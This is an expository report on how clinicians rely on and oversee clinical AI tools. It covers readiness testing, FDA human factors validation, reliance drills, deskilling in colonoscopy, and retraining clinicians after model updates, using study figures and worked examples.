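### Clinicians who keep their own wrong answers

The largest set of results from this kind of test suggests that clinicians reject right advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulated studies involving more than 300 medical professionals. The tasks included interpreting knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and videos of the gut. Each participant recorded a diagnosis, saw the answer of an AI system that was usually about 80% accurate, and then gave a final diagnosis.

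When the AI contradicted them, participants changed their answer 28% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues did not report RSR or RAIR, but their pooled figures imply an RSR of about 0.8 and a RAIR of about one third. Participants therefore kept most of their right answers and about two thirds of their wrong ones. If the radiologist in the last table had these scores, she and the tool together would read about 939 scans correctly, one fewer than the tool alone.

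The share of mistakes that clinicians corrected varied by task. The 12 radiologists who read knee scans seem to have corrected only about one in seven of their mistakes. Seven orthopaedic specialists who read spinal X-rays corrected perhaps three in four, though they read only 12 images each.

Cabitza and colleagues also report an "appropriate reliance" score of 0.28, which sounds worse than it is. Bjelogrlic and colleagues describe it as well below chance, but 0.5 on this measure does not correspond to guessing. The score is the number of successes divided by all cases, including those in which the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. When both were right, the case counts as a success only if the clinician became more confident. The AI contradicted the clinician's first opinion in 27% of cases, so even if clinicians had decided ideally in all of those, most of the score would still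 depend on changes in confidence.

The evidence for under-reliance is stronger, but recording a diagnosis first may have made participants reluctant to change it. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's suggestions from the start and followed many wrong ones. Hospitals where clinicians record their own reading first should therefore watch RAIR especially closely, while those that show the advice from the start have more reason to worry about over-reliance.

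### Knowing when one is unsure

To use a second opinion well, a clinician needs some idea of when she needs one. Martin (2026) tested this in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* by reanalysing an experiment in which 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. He measured each radiologist's accuracy without AI and her calibration, meaning how closely her average confidence matched that accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% sure on average and right 90% of the time has a calibration gap of five percentage points.

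AI raised average accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more, as one would expect, since they had more mistakes to correct. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better calibration also gained more. Radiologists whose calibration score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between radiologists) gained an extra 0.49 percentage points on average, nearly as much as the average gain from AI.

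These are associations, and nobody in the experiment received training in calibration. The result was also no longer statistically significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration, or when he looked only at the 159 radiologists who had read different cases with and without AI. His main measure can also miss problems, because a radiologist who is too sure of blurred scans and not sure enough of sharp ones may have no gap on average.

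The finding is still a good reason to record confidence during a readiness test, and doing so takes a few seconds per scan. If a radiologist is 90% sure of her first readings but right on only 70% of them, the trainer can show her those figures. She may then look more carefully at the tool's answer when it differs from her own.

### Small tests and pass marks

A radiologist who catches 8 of 10 planted errors scores 80%, but her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 49% to 94% (the 95% Wilson confidence interval, which suits small samples). A pass mark of 8 would therefore misclassify many people.

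| True rate of catching errors | Chance of scoring at least 8 out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 93% |

About a third of radiologists who really catch 80% of errors would fail, and one in six of those who catch only 60% would pass. To estimate one person's catch rate to within ten percentage points, the trainer would need about 60 planted errors. With six planted errors in every 30 scans and four minutes per scan, that test would take 20 hours.

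RAIR is even harder to measure for one person, because it depends on the radiologist's own mistakes, which the trainer cannot plant. If she misreads 5% of scans, she would have to read about 500 with correct AI advice to make 25 mistakes. The trainer can reduce that number by choosing scans that her colleagues misread. If she misreads half of those, 50 scans are enough.

Results for a group are much more precise. If ten radiologists each face ten planted errors and catch 80 of the 100, the plausible range for the group's true rate narrows to about 71% to 87%. The real uncertainty is somewhat greater, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. The radiologists should not all be given the same ten errors, because one unusually hard scan could lower everyone's score. A good average can still hide a struggling radiologist. Someone who catches only 3 of 10 errors is unlikely to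 have a true rate above about 60%, so she should practise more and take another test before she oversees the tool alone.

A hospital can therefore use the group's results to decide whether to start using a tool, and use individual results mainly for feedback. Neither the EU AI Act nor the FDA sets a pass mark for clinicians, so the department, which knows its own patients, is best placed to choose one. It should set the mark before the test, and someone outside the department, such as the clinical safety officer, should select the scans, so that nobody can make the test too easy.

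Specialist societies could maintain shared sets of test cases so that hospitals can compare results. Cabitza and colleagues want regulators and professional bodies to make well-judged reliance a criterion for approving second-opinion systems. They also propose grades for their score, from "insufficient" (below 0.2) to "excellent" (0.6 and above), but they do not tie these grades to any level of harm to patients.

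### The FDA's validation testing

Before selling a device, a manufacturer may run its own readiness test, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing, to show that the intended users can operate the final product without serious errors. The FDA revised its main guidance on the subject, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, on 3 August 2026, for the first time since 2016. According to a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL, *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision mainly updates terms and definitions and leaves the expectations for validation testing unchanged.

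The 2016 text describes those expectations in detail. The manufacturer's own employees cannot normally take part. Participants perform every critical task under realistic conditions, without help and without thinking aloud, since people do not think aloud at work. The manufacturer decides beforehand what counts as success. Observers record errors as well as close calls, in which a user makes a mistake but recovers before it could cause harm.

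Test participants should receive about the same training as real users, in the same format, and none at all if most real users would get none. If customers will receive a 20-minute video about the embolism tool, the supplier cannot give participants a day with an instructor. The test should not immediately follow the training, because people forget. A break of an hour is sometimes enough, but the FDA suggests one or more days when forgetting could itself create a risk. If participants still make errors on critical tasks and the manufacturer proposes more training, it has to supply data showing that the extra training works.

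The FDA generally recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways that affect how they use it. Radiologists and emergency doctors would probably count as two groups, which makes 30 people. The reason why 15 can be enough is a matter of probability. If a problem affects 15% of users, the chance that it appears at least once among 15 people is:

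1 − 0.85¹⁵ ≈ 0.91, or 91%

A test with 15 users has only a 54% chance of revealing a problem that affects 5% of users. Even if none of the 15 has a particular problem, it could still affect up to about 18% of users. The test is good at finding common problems so that the manufacturer can fix them, but it doesn't reliably measure how often clinicians will follow wrong advice.

A hospital may never see the results, and the FDA may not receive them either. In *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, Lenz (2026), a regulatory specialist, explains that a companion document of May 2026 helps manufacturers decide whether to submit validation data. Manufacturers consider how complex the user interface is, how long people have used it for the same purpose, and whether existing risk controls are adequate. The FDA recommends that they keep human factors information even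 if they do not submit it, so a hospital can ask for the report before it buys. The hospital should check who took part in the test, what training they had, and how long after the training they were tested.

The hospital can apply the same principles to its own test by giving staff the training it will actually use and waiting before testing them. A test one day after training is weak evidence of what a radiologist will remember in six months, so a few staff could take a second test later.

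### Freeze-and-ask tests

Some clinicians oversee a system that acts continuously, such as a pump that adjusts an anaesthetic by itself. They need situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of what is happening. CIEHF describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving the relevant information, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next.

The best-known test is the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT. The trainer runs a simulation, stops it without warning and asks questions about each level. For the anaesthetic pump, these might be:

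- **Perception.** What is the patient's blood pressure, and how fast is the pump delivering the drug?
- **Understanding.** Why did the pump reduce the dose two minutes ago?
- **Anticipation.** A colleague has just given a sedative by hand and has not recorded it. How will the pump respond?

The last question also tests the anaesthetist's mental model. CIEHF points out that an autonomous pump has no information about a drug that nobody has documented. The pump will therefore carry on as before, at least until the patient's readings change.

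SAGAT takes a lot of preparation, because someone must work out what the clinician needs to know at each moment and write realistic scenarios. It also interrupts the work, and people who expect questions may watch the screen more closely than usual. CIEHF lists alternatives, including questions asked without pausing the work, ratings by expert observers and eye tracking. Clinicians can also rate their own awareness afterwards, but those who missed a change will not know their awareness was poor.

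A radiologist needs this test less, because a scan does not change while she reads it. But she also has to notice when the tool stops working properly. A trainer could give her 40 scans for suspected clots, none of them flagged by the tool, and then ask whether anything about the tool seemed unusual. She should answer that it has probably failed.

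## Keeping users' understanding accurate during routine use

A radiologist who has passed a readiness test keeps learning about the tool as she uses it on patients. But she no longer sees the correct answer after each scan, and the cases she does learn from are not a representative sample of the tool's work.

### What experience teaches

The embolism tool is right on 94% of scans for a suspected clot, so a good reader almost always agrees with it, and each agreement gives her a little more reason to trust it. She encounters few errors, particularly if she reads few of these scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied an American hospital system in which the median radiologist read 5.4 of them a month, or about 65 a year. At that rate, the tool would give her about four wrong answers a year, including one or two missed clots.

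A clinician may not find out when she has misjudged one of the tool's flags. Suppose the tool flags a blood clot that isn't there and she accepts the flag. The patient takes blood thinners and has no further trouble, so nobody has a reason to question the diagnosis, and she remembers the flag as correct. If she dismisses a correct flag instead, the patient may return with a larger clot, and a colleague may tell her. When she hears about only the second kind of mistake, she learns to accept flags whether or not they are correct. She may also never hear of a clot that she and the tool both missed.

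### A pulmonary embolism tool over five years

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied data on 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, signed by 389 radiologists at eight sites. The sites introduced an FDA-cleared AI tool between August 2019 and July 2022. When the tool detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the reading list and displayed an orange alert with a heatmap over the suspicious area. The alert nearly always arrived after the radiologist had opened the scan, so it served more as a second opinion than as a way to sort the list.

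Radiologists and the tool agreed on 96.7% of scans. But radiologists rejected 30% of the scans that the tool flagged for a clot in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. When the tool found no clot, radiologists diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

Individual radiologists varied widely around these averages. The rejection rate at the 95th percentile, which represents the most sceptical radiologists, was about 65% of flags at first, fell to 30% by the second year and was back at about 50% by the fifth. The median fell from about 20% to zero. Women rejected 11.6% of flags and men 18.0%. Years of experience made no clear difference, so a department cannot use seniority to guess whose habits have changed.

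Some of this spread is probably chance. The tool flagged about 11% of scans, so a radiologist who reads 65 a year sees about seven flags. If her true rejection rate were 12%, she would have a 41% chance of accepting all seven. She would then appear never to question the tool, when she may just not have seen a doubtful flag that year.

### Better calibration or less checking

The drop from 30% to 12% could be a good or a bad sign. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or may have gradually stopped checking them. They add that institutional incentives, such as avoiding liability for a missed clot, could have encouraged agreement with the flags. The supplier also improved the interface over the period, and the group of radiologists changed between the first year and the second.

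The embolism tool illustrates why the rejection rate is not enough to judge whether users understand a tool accurately. Of every 100 flags it raises on scans for a suspected clot, 82 are correct and 18 are false. The table gives hypothetical figures for a first year and two alternative second years.

| | Right flags rejected | False flags rejected | Total rejected | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
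| First year | 14 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Second year, better calibration | 0 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Second year, less checking | 7 | 5 | 12 | 20 |

A manager who saw only the total would think the two second years were identical. Even in the better one, radiologists accept six false flags, because 18 flags are false and they reject only 12. The tool in the American study may have raised fewer false flags than in this example. The researchers compared its answers with the radiologists' own signed reports, which cannot show whether the tool or the radiologist was right.

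Patients' death rates and the share of scans with a diagnosed clot hardly changed after the tool arrived, but both are imprecise measures of whether anyone checks a flag. Follow-up scans provide more specific evidence. Of 35,896 patients scanned with AI, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days. In cases where the radiologist had first diagnosed a clot and the tool had not, both found no clot on 54% of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot within a month.

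Independent re-reading would show whether radiologists' calibration had improved or their checking had declined. Experts would read a sample of flagged scans from each year, including both accepted and rejected flags, without seeing the tool's answer or the original report. If calibration had improved, they would find that radiologists rejected fewer correct flags and still caught most of the false ones. If checking had declined, they would find more false flags in the signed reports. Planting errors can also distinguish the two explanations, but only for current practice.

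Records of what radiologists look at are of limited help. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image in an alert. Radiologists who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who did so for 8% or 45% of alerts agreed with 81%. The researchers suggest that the 8% group bypassed the alerts, while the 45% group examined them and sometimes disagreed. If so, radiologists with opposite habits can have the same agreement rate.

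### Alerts that follow the clinician's own work

Experience with an AI system seems to have improved clinicians' work at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda first gave these officers an assistant based on a language model, which they had to open by pressing a button. They used it in about 60% of visits and in many cases did not follow correct advice.

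In January 2025 Penda replaced its earlier tool with AI Consult, which runs GPT-4o in the background and checks the record each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it before continuing. In early tests, red alerts about missing details of the patient's history appeared so often that Penda relaxed the threshold, since clinicians who see too many alerts start to ignore them all.

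The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Several of the study's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model.

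The benefit grew after an introductory period, when Penda began working actively with clinicians to help them understand the tool and to make them more willing to use it. Korom and colleagues count this work as one of three conditions for success, along with a capable model and a good fit with clinical routine. Penda was still adjusting the software during the introductory period, so the comparison does not show how much the work with clinicians contributed.

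Over the study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's initial output was red fell from 45% to 35%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid errors before any alert appeared. Some of the fall may reflect fuller notes, because a missing blood pressure reading is enough to trigger a red alert, but a clinician who now measures blood pressure before choosing a test has still improved.

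A clinician could acknowledge a red alert from an AI system and change nothing, so a clinic that uses such a system should count the visits that end with a red alert unresolved and review a sample of them. Some of these alerts will point to errors that the clinician ignored, and others will be false alarms that she was right to overrule.

The timing of the advice may explain why these clinicians learned. AI Consult responds after they have written their own assessment, so each alert is a little like feedback in a practice session. Software that marks findings while clinicians are still searching gives them less chance to discover what they would have missed.

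### Detection without AI after routine use

Colonoscopy software works in this second way, marking possible polyps on the screen as the doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors may lose skill through lack of use, a problem called deskilling that Bainbridge described in process plants. The usual measure of their skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

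*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

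Something other than lost skill could have caused the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy did not change.

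In the later period, doctors using the AI software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the same doctors had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues think this supports their explanation, and that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison group have already lost some skill. But a change in the patients would produce the same pattern, and would more simply explain why the rate was lower both with and without the software.

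A Norwegian trial did not find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
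| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The raw percentages are hard to compare because some of these doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, their later results without AI were about the same as before (odds ratio 1.03), so there was no sign that they had gained or lost skill. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly either, but the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial therefore makes a large loss of skill less likely but does not rule it out.

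In his October 2026 review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. Budzyń and colleagues had described that study as hypothesis-generating in December 2025. The study justifies modest precautions, such as regular practice without AI, but not withholding a system that helps patients.

### What hospitals do now

Diaz (2026), in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, reported in October that hospitals were introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has published a curriculum on the safe use of AI. There is much less evidence of what hospitals do year after year.

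Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects involved clinicians in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch, so they offer hospitals no model to copy. Yesil concludes that oversight ends when the software goes live. That goes further than the finding, because researchers writing about a system's launch may leave out what the hospital did next.

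According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored AI in any way after introducing it in 2024. This monitoring may track only the model's accuracy and not how clinicians use it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist for the British National Health Service and applies it retrospectively to two AI projects. At launch, workforce readiness, local testing and rules for when to stop were less complete than data protection and purchasing. Staff were also unsure whom to turn to when they disagreed with the AI.

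### Feedback on disagreements

A hospital can correct much of the bias in everyday experience by telling clinicians how their decisions turned out. In the American study, radiologists and the tool disagreed on 3.3% of scans. At that rate, a department with 1,000 scans a year would have 33 disagreements. An expert spending four minutes on each scan could re-read them all in a little over two hours.

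Only 3.8% of the American patients had another scan within 30 days, so waiting for patients' outcomes would leave most of these cases unresolved. The expert should instead re-read the original scan without knowing which answer came from the radiologist, and use later scans and diagnoses where they exist. Each radiologist then receives her own cases, with the image, her report, the tool's answer and the expert's verdict. Rates should be reported only for the department, because seven flags a year are too few to give one person a meaningful rejection rate.

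The hospital should review a random sample of cases where the radiologist and the tool agree, as well as their disagreements. Reviewing only disagreements would never reveal a false flag that the radiologist accepted, or a clot that she and the tool both missed. It would also single out people who disagree, and a radiologist who dislikes having her work reviewed could avoid it by agreeing with the tool. If one in 100 scans that both called clear contains a clot, a random sample of 100 of those scans has a 63% chance of including at least one missed clot.

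### Planted errors in routine work

Feedback arrives slowly because real errors are rare. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes reliance drills, in which an investigator secretly adds a mistake to the AI's advice and checks whether the user rejects it. Companies test their employees in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

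Their method has five steps:

1. **Choose the error.** It must matter, and the user must be able to catch it. Hunter and colleagues call people over-reliant only when they follow advice on a problem that they would have solved better alone.
2. **Assess the risk.** An unannounced drill during real work is the most realistic, but the investigator must be able to stop it before anyone comes to harm. If she cannot be sure of that, the drill belongs in a separate test environment.
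3. **Run the drill.**
4. **Look for harm.** The investigator corrects any effects of the false advice and watches for less obvious ones, such as anxious staff.
5. **Respond.** A user who misses the error first gets a warning, and a course if the problem continues. If many users fail, the hospital may have to change the workflow or withdraw the system.

Hunter and colleagues discuss drills in medicine only through a hypothetical example in which doctors approve AI-drafted emails to patients. They do not test whether drills reduce errors, and they acknowledge that drills could backfire. Staff may resent being tricked, become too suspicious of good advice, or switch to AI tools that the hospital does not monitor. The investigator debriefs staff after each drill and explains its purpose, which is meant to limit these effects.

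Drills for the embolism tool are safer with old scans, whose answers are known, than with new patients' scans. If the investigator hid the flag on a new scan and the radiologist missed the clot, the patient could go home untreated. When old scans are placed on the reading list instead, no patient is waiting for the result, and the radiologist's working conditions are almost the same as usual. After she signs her report, the system shows her that the scan was a drill and gives the correct answer.

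A hospital should tell staff that drills take place, but not when, and let them suspend drills during an emergency or staff shortage. It should also ask the supplier before changing what the software displays, because the change might conflict with the instructions for use.

Ten radiologists could each receive two old scans a month, one with wrong advice and one with correct advice. The scan with correct advice tests whether they reject good advice, and it keeps them from learning that the tool is always wrong on old scans. Over a year, this takes about 16 hours of reading time across the department, plus time to prepare the cases, and provides 120 planted errors. If the radiologists catch 96 of them, or 80%, the plausible range for the department's catch rate is about 72% to 86%.

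### Practice without the system

In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice is acceptable because clinicians can give more attention to the rest of a task when a tool reliably takes over part of it. They consider this loss unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend scheduling periods with the AI switched off, in simulation or routine work, and auditing performance separately with and without it.

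Switching the tool off in routine work deprives some patients of whatever benefit it brings. A department can avoid this by testing radiologists on old scans. It could give each radiologist 30 scans twice a year, without the tool's answers, and compare the results with earlier rounds. If radiologists already record their own reading before they see the tool's answer, they get practice on every scan, and the hospital gets a running measure of their accuracy. That measure may be a little misleading. In a mammography experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, readers detected less when they expected AI support.

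Small units will struggle to detect a loss of skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a unit would need about 820 colonoscopies without AI in each of the two periods being compared. A smaller unit could combine its results with those of other units or use a fixed set of test videos, so that differences between patients don't affect the comparison.

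### When to retrain, and whom

Hospitals often repeat training once a year, which is easy to manage, but clinicians may accept false flags for months before the next session. Hospitals should also provide a refresher when the data show a problem. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists which metrics should trigger action as an unanswered research question, so each hospital has to set its own limits. The table gives suggested limits for the embolism tool, which raises about 220 flags in 1,000 scans for a suspected clot, 40 of them false. If radiologists rejected only the false flags, the number of rejections would usually vary by chance between about 29 and 51.

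| Signal | Possible cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 29 of 220 flags rejected | Radiologists accept false flags | Re-read accepted flags, then practise on false ones |
| More than 51 of 220 flags rejected | Radiologists reject right flags, or the tool raises more false ones | Test the tool before retraining anyone |
| Fewer planted errors caught than in the readiness test | Less checking | Find out whether workload has risen, then repeat the practice session |
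| Lower accuracy on old scans without the tool | Loss of skill | Schedule more unaided reading |

Staff should not have to attend a refresher for a problem that training cannot solve. Duke Health's *Comment* (2026) summarises a commentary in which van de Sande and two colleagues say effective oversight requires time, authority and a practical way to intervene, as well as knowledge of the system. If radiologists catch fewer planted errors because the department has raised their quota, they need more time for each scan. Any change to the system itself calls for its own training, regardless of the refresher schedule or the monitoring data.

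New staff need onboarding before their first scan with the tool. The AI period in the American study lasted up to five years, but radiologists were active for an average of only 1.7 years of it, so a single course at launch would have missed many later users. The quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans had a median of seven scans in total. Radiologists who read so few cannot learn a tool's weaknesses from experience, and they will rarely appear in the data that trigger a refresher.

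The simplest safeguard is to link the login to training, so that only people who have completed the training see the tool's answers. A temporary doctor covering one night could read the hospital's one-page guide and work through five teaching cases in about half an hour. If there is no time for that, she should read scans without the tool, and a trained colleague can check its flags in the morning. But a flagged clot might wait until then, so a hospital that relies on the tool to catch urgent cases at night needs a trained reader on call.

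## Retraining when the system changes

An update to the embolism tool can immediately make some of a radiologist's knowledge of it wrong. An update is any change to the model, its alert threshold, its inputs or its interface after users finish their training. Suppliers usually release a new model because it makes fewer mistakes, but some of its mistakes may be new, and users will not be looking for them.

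*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* gives the example of a doctor who uses a system that predicts which patients will return to hospital to decide who should join a costly support programme. She has learned to trust its advice on elderly patients. The developer then replaces the system with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know about the change, so she keeps accepting its advice on these patients when she should now question it.

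### What happens to users after an update

Bansal and colleagues tested this with Marvin, the adviser in their assembly-line game. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports the experiment in full, and the paper on backward compatibility describes it more briefly. Paid online workers each judged 150 objects. Marvin was right 80% of the time until the 75th object, when the researchers replaced it with a version that was right 85% of the time.

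Before the update, Marvin failed on objects with two particular features, such as blue squares. After the update, one group's Marvin still failed on the same kind of object. A second group's Marvin failed on only some of these objects, such as small blue squares, so it made no new errors. The third group's Marvin failed on some objects it had previously judged correctly.

Players did better after an update that added no new errors. With the third version, they did worse than players who had kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust the new version. Their results later settled, but a radiologist gets much less feedback than the players did and could take far longer to relearn.

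Even when people get the chance to learn, they can be slow to recover. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants chose moves with an AI adviser whose quality dropped after the 20th trial. Their final moves were good 69.6% of the time shortly before the drop, 20.8% in the five trials after it and 32.8% in the next five. Their own first choices hardly changed, so the problem was how they handled the advice. Among the 48 participants who had done well enough beforehand for a fair comparison, only about four got back to at least 90% of their earlier level. However, this adviser became worse overall, which is not supposed to happen in a product update.

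Users may keep trusting an AI system after an update makes it worse. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), a paper on helping people judge whether an updated AI system has improved, cites research in which users often did this, and work on automation bias in which people assumed by default that the system had improved.

There is very little clinical evidence on retraining clinicians when a system changes. No published study appears to have followed clinicians through an update to a system they use on patients and measured whether they caught the new errors. The case for retraining rests on experiments with laypeople, arithmetic, and simulations on patient data.

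### Measuring how much has changed

In software engineering, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. Bansal and colleagues apply the idea to users' expectations. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*)) · *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*)) ÷ Σ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))

Here *h*₁ is the old version, *h*₂ is the new one, and *A* is 1 if a version's answer to case *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong.

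Suppose the supplier of the embolism tool releases a version that is right on 955 of 1,000 scans, up from 940.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 915 | 25 | 940 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 955 | 45 | 1,000 |

Compatibility is 915 ÷ 940, or 97.3%. The score is high partly because no update with these two accuracy figures could score below 95.2%. Even if all 45 errors were new, the two versions would still agree on 895 right answers. The number of new errors is easier to interpret. Of the 45 remaining errors, 25 are on scans where users had learned to trust the tool.

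Those 25 errors can outweigh the 40 that the update removed. Suppose a radiologist catches 60% of the errors she has learned to expect and 20% of those she has not. Assuming for simplicity that she expects all 60 of the old version's errors, she misses 24 of them. With the new version, she misses 8 of the 20 familiar errors and 20 of the 25 new ones, for a total of 28. The new version makes fewer errors, but more of them reach patients. The update reduces the number she misses only if she catches more than 36% of the new errors. If retraining raised that figure to 60%, she would miss only 18 errors in total.

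She may also reject good advice if she still distrusts the system on the 40 scans that the old version got wrong and the new version gets right.

The compatibility score weights all errors equally, so a hospital should also calculate it for missed clots alone. Suppose the old version found 180 of 200 clots, and the new one finds 185 but misses 9 of the 180 that the old one found. Compatibility for clots is then 95%, which is lower than the overall figure even though the new version finds more clots in total.

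A new error also matters less if users already distrust the tool on that kind of case. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" if the new version is right in every case where a particular user trusted the old version and it was right. Two radiologists who trust the tool on different kinds of cases can therefore face different risks from the same update. The developer cannot build a version for each radiologist, so the general score is a practical substitute.

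### Training a model to keep its right answers

Developers normally train a new model to be as accurate as possible, without considering which cases the old one got right. Bansal and colleagues simulated this by training one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. Across three tasks and two types of model, compatibility, the share of the old model's correct predictions that the new one also got right, ranged from 40% to 76%. The lowest score came from a simple model that predicted deaths in hospital, even though its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77.

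Clinical products should rarely score as low as 40%. An update that is at least as accurate as its predecessor can score 40% only if the old version was right on no more than 62.5% of cases, and few hospitals would buy such a system. The simulation does show that a better model can get cases wrong that its predecessor got right.

To protect those answers, Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

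*L*c = *L* + λ · *D*

*L* is the usual penalty for wrong or uncertain answers. *D* is the same penalty, counted only on cases the old model got right. The total penalty is therefore larger for a new error than for one the old model also made, and λ sets how much larger. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further gains required larger losses. The researchers also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's output, but this preserved the old model's mistakes.

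This score only works when a model's answers are clearly right or wrong, but many clinical models only rank patients by risk. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a measure for those models. It uses pairs of patients in which one had the outcome, such as death, and the other did not. A model ranks a pair correctly if it gives the patient who had the outcome the higher risk. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs the old model ranked correctly that the new one also ranks correctly.

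In their small example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model ranks 26 correctly and the new one 28, but the new model gets one of the original 26 wrong. Compatibility is 25 ÷ 26, or 96%. As with the embolism tool, the lowest possible score depends on how good the models are:

lowest compatibility = (old AUC + new AUC − 1) ÷ old AUC

For this example it is 24 ÷ 26, or 92%.

The measure has the advantage of not depending on the alert threshold. Ötles and colleagues give an example in which two models both rank every pair correctly, yet the ordinary score is 50%, 75% or 100% depending on the new model's threshold. The measure suits a nurse who uses a risk list to decide whom to see first, because she relies on the order. It would be less useful to a nurse who sees only alerts, because a new threshold can change every alert without changing the order.

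Ötles and colleagues also built the measure into model training. For models predicting death in hospital from intensive care records, this raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) compared with existing ways of selecting a model, or about two more pairs kept in every 100, without a significant loss of AUC. No clinicians took part, so it is unknown whether they would notice the difference.

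### Kinds of update

Some updates leave the model alone and still change what its answers mean. The table sets out six kinds.

| Change | Effect on the user's mental model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Old rules about where it fails may be wrong, and new errors appear | The embolism tool improves after lung surgery but misses clots on scans with faint contrast dye |
| New threshold | The ranking stays the same, but a flag and its absence both mean something else | With a lower threshold, 66% of flags are right instead of 82%, and one in 71 unflagged scans shows a clot instead of one in 39 |
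| New patient group | Accuracy figures and habits from the old group no longer apply | In cancer check-ups, only 27% of flags are right |
| New interface | Beliefs about accuracy hold, but the task changes | The flag appears before the radiologist's own reading instead of after it |
| New scanner or data feed | The tool changes its behaviour although nobody has changed the tool | Images look different after an upgrade, and false flags multiply |
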